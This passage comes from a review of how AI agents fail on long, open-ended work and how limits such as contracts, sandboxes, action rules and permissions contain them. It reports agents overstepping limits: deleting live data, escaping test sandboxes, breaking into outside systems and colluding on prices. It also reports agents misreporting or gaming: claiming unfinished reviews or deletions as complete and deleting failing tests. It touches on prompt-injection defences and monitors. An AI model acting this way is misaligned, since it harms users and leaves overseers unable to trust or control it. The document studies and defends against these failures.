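Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues produced by planting errors in a model's history. But hard tasks also produce clusters of mistakes, so the figures don't show how much one mistake caused the next.

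Not every failure begins with one early mistake. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues could not have found this, because they marked a decisive error in every failed run. Their agreement with Rahman and colleagues is also weaker support than it seems, because both groups took many of their terminal runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer.

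Some runs that passed their tests also contained serious faults. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary and 75% irreversible. In one run that the benchmark counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Recovery depends on feedback

Software-repair agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues think feedback explains the difference, because tests in software repair expose mistakes the agent has missed and confirm when it has fixed them. Differences in task difficulty may also explain part of the gap.

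The point at which agents break down also varies with the type of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in four settings. Success on web tasks collapsed after very small extensions, while success on operating system and database tasks held up for longer. The steepest early fall was in controlling a pair of simulated robot arms.

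| Length of the robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests about nine tasks at each level, with three runs of each. Even with so few runs, the drop is too large to be chance. The model had to write out every movement before the robot started, so it couldn't see a dropped block and try again. The result shows how quickly success can fall when an agent has no opportunity to correct itself.

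The levels are hard to compare across settings because one extension might add a permission check or two to an operating-system task but a whole extra task to a web one. Web agents may therefore appear to break sooner partly because their tasks grew faster. Wang, Bai and colleagues also identified poor planning, forgotten instructions and limited memory as major causes of failure. They used an LLM to assign the causes and compared its labels with a person's on 40 runs, which gave an agreement score of 0.84.

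### Other models also struggle to find the mistake

A second model could in principle correct mistakes that the agent doesn't. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in completed runs. The best score was 27% on software repair and 32% on terminal work. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time.

Failures are harder to catch while they are still developing. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. It identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

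The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. A vague task has no full written requirements, so a monitor would have less to compare the agent's behaviour with.

Training a model specifically to locate mistakes seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs with labelled mistakes, and it located mistakes better than the much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On software repair, it rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing among attempts only works where the unused ones do no damage.

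### Do the findings hold for agents in late 2026?

None of these studies analysed failures by the strongest models of late 2026, so some of the findings are probably out of date. Better models should make fewer mistakes caused by missing knowledge or skill. They also fail less often. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study passed 19% to 45% of their tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, passed about 82% on a later version of the benchmark.

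It is less clear that the remaining failures have become easier to notice. A command that fails silently gives a new model no more information than an old one, so the new model has to think of checking the result. Wang and colleagues cite three preprints from September and October 2026 that suggest agents still often miss or conceal such problems:

- When a tool returned an explicit error, agents flagged it in 91% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they flagged it in 59%.
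- Coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.
- Agents placed on a computer desktop where something had already gone wrong recognised the problem at most 44% of the time.

As models get better at handling visible errors, silent ones may make up a growing share of failures, even if the total number falls. Testing this would require the same kind of step-by-step analysis on current agents, preferably on live systems. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no agent changed a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes like the renamed account, which persist after the run ends.

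## What happens when agents get open-ended work in realistic settings?

Agents given open-ended work usually complete most of the individual tasks, but they overlook useful information, lose money or do damage where nobody has set a limit. Newer models do clearly better in simulated businesses, and one real shop mostly stopped losing money after its operators changed both the model and the shop's procedures. The evidence from real use is limited to a few small trials and the incidents that someone chose to report.

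### Messiness and length

The messiness analysis in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* tried to separate the effect of messiness from that of length. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of the 16 factors each task had. The researchers then predicted agents' success rate on each task from its length and subtracted this prediction from the actual rate. The loss of about eight percentage points per factor comes from these differences.

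Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation in the differences between agents' actual success rates and those predicted from task length (R² = 0.25), so other factors mattered more. The linear trend also can't hold for much messier work. At the messiness the researchers estimated for writing a research paper, it would put agents' success rate 47 to 96 percentage points below the rate predicted from task length, which for many tasks would be below zero.

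The same study includes a small test of real changes that METR needed in its own software. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. An employee did it in under five minutes, an outside contractor took more than an hour and a half, and the agents failed in all 30 runs. Across these jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as employees, and agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. Real work is therefore messy partly because it depends on background knowledge that insiders never write down, and people without that knowledge are slower too.

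These agents date from 2025 or earlier, and messy tasks may differ from tidy ones in ways that METR did not score. Pu and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that loose task definitions themselves hurt performance, because it deleted information from tasks and left them otherwise unchanged.

### Exploring too little

METR's researchers read through runs and noticed that agents rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to send commands to another program. Agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error. In the customer database, an agent with the same habit would merge duplicates without first looking at the orders table.

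*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates failing to look for information (exploration) from failing to use what the agent has found (exploitation). The agent moves around a grid and sees only its own cell and the directions it can take. Some cells contain items that it has to activate in the right order to reach a goal. The items have random names such as D7UX, so general knowledge doesn't help.

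At each step, the agent's useful destinations are the unvisited cells it knows it can reach and the items it can already activate. If it can't activate any item yet, it has to explore. If it can activate the goal, or nothing remains to explore, it has to exploit. Otherwise it can do either. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error.

This rule would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, because every move brings it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also calculate a staleness score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

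S = (E − V + 1) + Σ max(*m* − 2, 0) + Σ max(*n* − 2, 0)

Here E is the number of different links between cells that the agent has used, V is the number of different cells, *m* is how often it used each link and *n* is how often it visited each cell. The first part counts closed loops, and the others count every use of a link or visit to a cell after the second. An agent can enter a dead end and come back without a penalty, but if it keeps going back and forth, S rises and the moves count as errors.

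Park and colleagues tested 13 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 100% success rate. Differences in exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. The test partly guarantees this result, because an agent can't reach the goal without first finding the items, and an agent that finds few items has few chances to misuse them.

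Changing the harness produced the more useful result. A simple program added a summary to each input, listing the visited cells, the reachable unvisited cells and the items ready to activate, all of which were already in the agent's history.

| Model | Success without the summary | Success with the summary | Exploration error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% | Fell from 0.297 to 0.053 |
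| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% | Fell from 0.172 to 0.030 |

Each percentage is based on only 27 runs, but the gains are large. These two models seem to have failed mainly because they lost track of where they had been. In Khanal and colleagues' study, the notes the model wrote for itself mostly did harm. A program that records facts by fixed rules may avoid that problem, but only if someone knows in advance which facts matter.

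A list also helped in a test of simulated laboratory work. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements to use on new candidates or on retesting promising ones. Three models used most of the budget on retesting. A list of untried candidates reduced this retesting, and on real protein data it made two of them choose much better. On synthetic data, one model made the opposite mistake of trusting single readings, and all five made worse final choices than a basic script. *Failing to Explore* (2026) also found that simple programs beat language models at such searches. In one task, models often settled on an early good result and used the rest of their budget searching near it.

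### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, created Vending-Bench in 2025 to test whether an agent could run a simulated vending machine for a long time. Some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule. The company's successor benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and scores the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

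The table shows the leaderboard as of September 2026, with each model's result averaged over five runs. The last column compares each result with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 17% |
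| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 | 14% |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, Claude Opus 5's balance typically varied from run to run by about 19% of its average, and GPT-6 Astra's by 7%. If they are standard errors, the variation was about 42% and 15%. Either way, the best model was also the steadiest of the five relative to its average. The comparison with people is weaker, because the $63,000 is an estimate for a good strategy, not the result of a person playing the simulation.

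The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A real owner could face legal trouble for such an agreement, but if it worked, it would raise a score based only on money.

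TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company where one agent renamed a user account instead of finding the right colleague, tests office work more broadly. Some of its 175 tasks require information from simulated colleagues. The best agent in the original 2024 paper, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24% of the tasks. A 2025 update raised the best score to 30%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are far behind current ones, so these scores mainly show how poor agents were at office work at the time.

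### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes similar work with real customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could decide prices and discounts itself.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. Several of its mistakes needed no outside pressure:

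- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, and sold them at a loss.

Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. After one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Nothing in the checkout system stopped it from selling below cost.

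In the strangest episode, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, which was helping to run the shop. It then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal the next day, after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and writing notes about a meeting with security that never happened. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

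A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, changed several things at once.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes and price changes | Also customer records, the cost of each item, a web browser and payment links |
| New product requests | Claudius often quoted a price immediately | Prompts told it to check price and delivery time first |
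| Other agents | None | A "CEO" and a designer of T-shirts and other merchandise |
| Result | The shop lost money | Weeks with a loss became rare |

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They made prices higher and delivery estimates longer, but more realistic.

The CEO agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of business. An overseer that runs on the same model can miss the same problems as the agent it oversees, which may explain why adding a manager helped so little.

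The improvement can't be credited to any single change. Claudius's model and tools got better, but the employees who bought from it had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

Some ordinary mistakes continued. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Claudius and the CEO were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. In both cases, the agent had authority to run a shop without clear limits on what that included.

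The agents were also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. One employee claimed, without evidence, that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff was the actual CEO. Wall Street Journal reporters later took over a machine and, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), manipulated it into giving away its whole inventory. Better business results don't show that an agent can resist manipulation, because it can be good at pricing and still believe a customer's false claims.

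### A café and a store

Andon Labs later gave agents larger businesses with human staff. In April 2026, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

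Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It handled repeated orders badly. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish used. A member of Andon Labs' staff thought that earlier orders had dropped out of its context window, so it could no longer take them into account. Including an inventory record in every input, like the summary that Park and colleagues added, might have prevented some of this. A spending limit for each type of supply would have reduced the cost.

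By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup. It was still not making a profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

An agent called Luna manages a store for Andon Labs in San Francisco. In August, it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager might well have done the same, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot reports that the store was losing money in September.

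The losses are weak evidence about the agents' ability, because many new cafés and shops run by people also lose money, and neither trial included a comparable business with a human manager. The forgotten orders and the forgotten policy are stronger evidence, because they point to a specific fault that a better harness could address.

### Unrequested actions in a shared laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

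Most of the serious failures involved manipulation. An agent called Ash, running on Kimi K2.5, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger invented an urgent problem. In another case, someone who did not own Ash asked it to delete a secret from its email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email program instead, with that person's approval. Ash's owner could no longer use the account on that machine, and the secret was still in the online mailbox even though Ash said it was gone. These agents needed a rule about who could give them orders, and better planning would not provide one.

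Two other cases are closer to unprompted overreach. In the first, a researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the programs running. The researcher designed the request to cause a loop but didn't ask for anything permanent. A time limit on background programs would have contained the mistake.

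In the second, Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. The paper calls the post autonomous, but also mentions that the owner had asked Ash to post about its day. Nobody had to approve the text before it went online. When one of the named researchers complained, Ash offered to remove the name, and under further pressure it agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it had no way to mute the conversation and kept replying.

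These agents did not typically take unrequested actions. They very rarely set themselves further steps, and usually asked people for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. Faulty scheduling software may have contributed, but the pattern continued after an update. Ji and colleagues' maintenance agents, by contrast, often acted on vague instructions without asking, so whether an agent asks first probably depends on the harness and the task as well as the model.

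Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Their results can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was safer than Kimi K2.5, because the agents faced different people and requests.

### Deleted databases and escaped tests

In the best-known incident from ordinary use, in July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had explicitly declared a freeze on changes, but no mechanism enforced it. The agent then said it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

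Such incidents have continued with stronger models. The reported deletion at PocketOS in 2026 also began with an agent working on a test system that could reach live data.

A series of incidents in July and August 2026 came from safety and cybersecurity tests instead of ordinary use. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several:

- OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
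- Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents. One went undetected for months.
- A model from Meta reached the internet during a test and breached another company's systems.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to its assigned challenge.

Accounts of the Hugging Face case differ on the agents' goal. TechTarget reports that they were trying to get the answers to an internal test. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

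In all of these cases, the agent had a goal and the test environment was supposed to limit how it pursued that goal, but the environment had an unintended opening. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, which a weaker model probably could not have done. Better models may make fewer careless mistakes like Mona's orders, but they can also find more ways to exploit a missing or faulty limit.

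Incidents can show that a failure is possible and which constraint was missing, but not how common the failure is. Ten reported deletions in a year could mean one in a thousand runs or one in ten million, depending on how many agents had access to a live database. Successful runs rarely make the news, and companies may keep quiet about failures. Reports can also increase while agents become more reliable. If use grew tenfold and the failure rate halved, there would be five times as many incidents. Small trials such as Project Vend give a fairer picture in this respect because they cover both successes and failures from the same period.

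### Do long unattended runs fail silently?

Some practitioners think successful long runs are rarer than they appear. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that when agents work on software for hours or days without help, the result is often broken and nobody notices. Agents may delete a failing test, or write code that returns the expected answer without doing the calculation. The next task then builds on the faulty result. Gorman, who trains software developers, recommends mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, because passing tests that miss such faults is weak evidence that the code works.

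Gorman gives no failure rates and overstates one case by saying that Anthropic's compiler didn't work. The compiler had real gaps, but it could build Linux. The mechanism is still plausible. In one of the 2026 studies that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents often skipped files and then claimed to have reviewed everything. Ash also reported a deletion that had not happened.

There is also good evidence that newer agents can finish very long work. METR's measurements had reached tasks of about 16 hours by May 2026. The computer check of the agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out an undetected error in the proof itself.

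The two views partly concern different claims. Gorman denies that long runs are *reliable*, while METR's 16 hours is a 50% horizon, meaning that agents are expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length. In OpenAI's September figures, people often stepped in during the longer tasks, so the runs may not be unattended either.

The strongest evidence of long successful runs comes from mathematics and software, where a program can test much of the result. The agent Mona had no such test for its napkin order. Staff could see that 6,000 was too many when the boxes arrived, but it had already spent the money.

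## How can an agent's task and permissions be limited, and does that help?

Limits on an agent work well for preventing actions that someone can describe in advance, such as deleting records from a live database. They do much less to prevent bad choices among the actions that are still allowed. They also cause agents to fail some tasks they would otherwise have completed, and they require people to write rules and answer questions.

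### Writing the task as a contract

A task contract states what the agent must achieve, what it may do and what it must leave alone. Wang and colleagues, who traced the faults in 95 failed runs, write it as

S = (G, I, A, B)

Here G is a test of the final state, I is a set of invariants (conditions that must stay true), A is the set of authorised actions and B is the budget. An agent completes the task if the final state passes G. To complete it within policy, the agent must also take only actions in A and keep every condition in I true.

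In the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", the contract did not allow changes to the company's user directory. The rename therefore broke the contract immediately, long before the run visibly failed.

People can easily leave out the invariants and the permitted actions, because the agent finishes the work without them. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, vague or missing constraints lowered the share of completed runs by only 2 percentage points, but lowered the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73 points. Someone who checks only whether the agent finished would not notice the violations. Gaps in the context, such as which data source to use, mainly raised the cost, adding about 66,600 tokens per run.

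Detailed instructions can help even when the goal is clear. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compared brief instructions with ones that gave exact file paths and data formats, on the same 12 tasks. The agent passed more checkpoints with the specific instructions, at a similar cost. The gains were large for tasks such as working out a client's net worth, but several tasks did not improve.

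Wang and colleagues judged that a contract fixed at the start could have helped with 67% of their 95 failures, although it was the most direct remedy in only 17 runs. They based this on reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with a contract. Only 4% of the failures began with a defective task description, but a contract can presumably help with other faults because it gives a checker something to compare the work with. It helps only if a program or a person makes that comparison.

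Pan and colleagues recommend describing the work as carefully as one would for a junior operator, while restricting the agent's authority as one would for an untrusted service account (a login for a program). Each procedure should then become a permission or a check that the agent cannot waive.

### Asking before starting

A person can write a good contract only if they know what to put in it. An agent can get some of the missing parts by asking questions, and in Pu and colleagues' experiment this reversed much of the drop in success.

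Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering the agents' questions could have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average success of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish much more of the work but would not have prevented most constraint violations. An agent that hasn't been told a file is off limits has little reason to ask about it, so the person has to state that kind of rule without being asked.

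How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. A developer may therefore be able to make an existing model ask more often, for example by requiring a question before it deletes anything the user has not specified.

The estimate assumes that the agent gets a complete answer and uses it correctly. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after the answers arrive. It adapted 100 software jobs for which clients on the freelance site Upwork had paid at least $4,000 each. Each of nine models questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. The researchers also quizzed each model on what the client wanted, in a separate run from the same conversation.

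GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz, but only 67% of its programs passed all their tests. For the weakest model, 39% did. Each job had about five quiz questions, and missing one requirement can make a whole program fail. Models that understood the requirements better also wrote better software, with a correlation of 0.89, though this may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

An agent that asks questions only at the start will also miss some requirements. On average, 69% of the requirements left out of the first request came up in the first quarter of the real conversations behind these jobs, and the rest came up later.

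Some questions waste the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that agents did better on software tasks after the researchers trained a model to ask for information that affects success and that users can supply. By this standard, an agent working on the customer database should ask whether to delete accounts that nobody has used since 2023, but not which tables refer to the customer ID, because the employee probably doesn't know and the agent can look it up.

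### Letting code choose the order of steps

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguished workflows, where code written in advance determines which model calls and tools run and in what order, from agents, where the model determines this. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

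A workflow for merging duplicate customers might look like this:

```
for each pair of customers with the same email address:
    answer = model("Same person? yes, no or unsure", pair)
    if answer is "yes":    move the orders, then merge the records
    if answer is "unsure": put the pair on a list for a person
```

The model can't skip a pair, repeat itself, delete inactive accounts or report success early, because it makes none of those decisions. It can still answer "yes" when the two records in a pair belong to different people. The workflow will also miss duplicates with different email addresses, which an agent free to explore the data might notice.

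The best-known comparison between setting an agent's steps in advance and letting it plan them comes from software repair. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Agentless, a system that always locates the bug, writes a repair and validates it, in that order. Agentless fixed bugs more effectively than agents that planned their own steps.

That result comes from older models, and the advantage has probably shrunk. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents built from 14 models and eight harnesses. As the models improved, the differences between harnesses became smaller.

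Workflows still have other advantages, mainly controllable cost and reproducibility, according to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025). The survey also counts it as a weakness that a developer has to decide which cases deserve deeper analysis, because analyzing every case that deeply wastes effort.

Some designs mix the two approaches. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) keeps the order of steps in code and lets the model reason freely within each step. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) does the same but also lets a step call functions that contain further model calls, so a hard case can use more model calls than an easy one.

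A company can also start with an agent and replace it later. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes turning proven agent runs into ordinary code. It puts token use at 10,000 to 50,000 for work directed by an agent, 1,000 to 5,000 for a workflow that calls a model at a few points, and zero for pure code. But the method suits only work that recurs in a similar form.

*Building an internal agent* is by an engineer at the company Imprint, who had expected a model with tools to handle workflows of any complexity. Imprint ended up also supporting workflows driven by code, because ordinary software solved some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly.

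### Limits on steps, spending and repetition

When the model chooses its own steps, the harness can still limit how many it takes. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each resource its own budget, such as 100,000 tokens or 50 calls to outside services, and ends the run when any one budget runs out, even if the others have barely been used.

A limit on steps saves money on failed runs but cuts off some slow successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, taking 40 steps on average, while the other 30 runs continue until they are stopped. With a limit of 500 steps, the 100 runs take 17,800 steps in total. A limit of 80 reduces the total to about 5,200, but if two of the successful runs needed more than 80 steps, they would now fail.

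Wang and colleagues judged that a rule for ending stalled runs could have applied to 40% of the failures they studied. It would have stopped the agent that reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner, but the agent would still have failed the task and left its account with the wrong name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions in that run, the rename and the message to the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent. A limit on steps would have taken effect too late to prevent either, so a budget should also count the actions that matter most, such as deletions, payments or messages to customers.

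### Sandboxes and least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that has no login for the live database can't delete it, however badly it misreads a request. Replit set this kind of limit by separating test databases from live ones.

A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes one for Claude Code. The operating system stops the agent from changing files outside its working folder, and a program outside the sandbox lets the agent connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits also apply to any program the agent starts.

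In the web version, the agent never holds the credentials for the company's code. When the agent tries to upload a change, an outside program checks that the change is going to the agreed place and then supplies the credentials.

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. The figure measures convenience, not how many mistakes the sandbox prevented. The agent can still damage anything inside the boundary, including the files it is working on. According to Anthropic's documentation, one version of the sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's built-in file tools run directly on the user's computer.

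Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that any task needing wider network access breaks the isolation. A developer who gets tired of this may turn the sandbox off.

Narrower tools can prevent some mistakes without removing any useful ability. While building a coding agent in 2024, Anthropic found that its model mishandled relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after changing folders. The developers changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without errors. A similar requirement might have helped GPT-5 in the run where it built a whole website in the wrong folder.

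### Rules checked before each action

A login can control which tables an agent may change, but it usually can't tell a sensible change from a foolish one. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed a small language for rules that examine each action in more detail. A rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, as in their example for a payment agent:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
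check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent tries to transfer money, the harness checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If so, it pauses and asks the user. Otherwise, the transfer goes ahead. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider. The condition is the difficult part, because someone has to write the function that decides who counts as family.

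The researchers tested the language on an agent that controls a robot arm, using both hazardous and safe instructions.

| Type of task | Carried out without rules | Carried out with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking or dropping objects | 78.6% | 0% |
| Damaging property | 68.8% | 0% |
| Creating a fire hazard | 28.6% | 0% |
| Safe tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |

The rules stopped every hazardous task, but they also blocked about 7% of the safe tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. For example, one rule lets the agent pour water only onto objects on an approved list, so it could not water a houseplant that nobody had listed.

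On programming tasks, the agent tried to run 422 programs after receiving risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected those 333 and judged 58 harmless, so flagging those 58 would interrupt users for no benefit.

The perfect score on hazardous tasks shows only that rules can block dangers people already know about, because Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules using detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 generated rules from a sample of cases, those rules caught 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the robot's hazards in new cases. The tests also began with instructions to do something dangerous, whereas agents doing ordinary work more often cause damage by misreading a harmless request.

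Some rules depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete a record only after making a backup. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) extends the idea to such cases, with rules about the order of tool calls, earlier events and the number of calls so far.

### Permissions that change with the task

Fixed rules have to suit every task an agent might receive, so they are often too loose for one job and too strict for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model write a list of permitted tool calls for each request, and the harness blocks all other calls.

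In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list requires posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools to read those emails and post the summary. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

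A separate program then compares the old and new permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update to the agent's policy needs approval, from a person or a preset rule, only if it would allow calls that the old policy did not. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of updates did this, so a person would not have had to approve many.

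Shi and colleagues designed Progent to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. On one benchmark, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed users' own tasks about as often as before. In these tests, every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically. When people carefully reviewed the expansions instead, no attacks succeeded.

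They probably overstate how much Progent would help with ordinary mistakes. An attacker typically wants the agent to use a tool that the task doesn't need, such as one that sends the user's inbox to a stranger. But an agent can delete the wrong customer with a tool that the task does need, and blocking unneeded tools wouldn't prevent that.

Vague requests also cause problems for the model that writes the permissions. Given "clean up the customer database", it would have to guess whether to allow deleting inactive accounts, just as the agent would. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can lead to overly broad permissions. Having people write the permissions doesn't fully solve this, since *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that handwritten policies are error-prone and that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies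 being correct and complete.

### Human approval

Many of these systems fall back on asking a person. Claude Code traditionally asked its user to approve each command or file change, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands deserve approval, a careful reviewer would approve 97%. A better test is whether people notice the dangerous commands.

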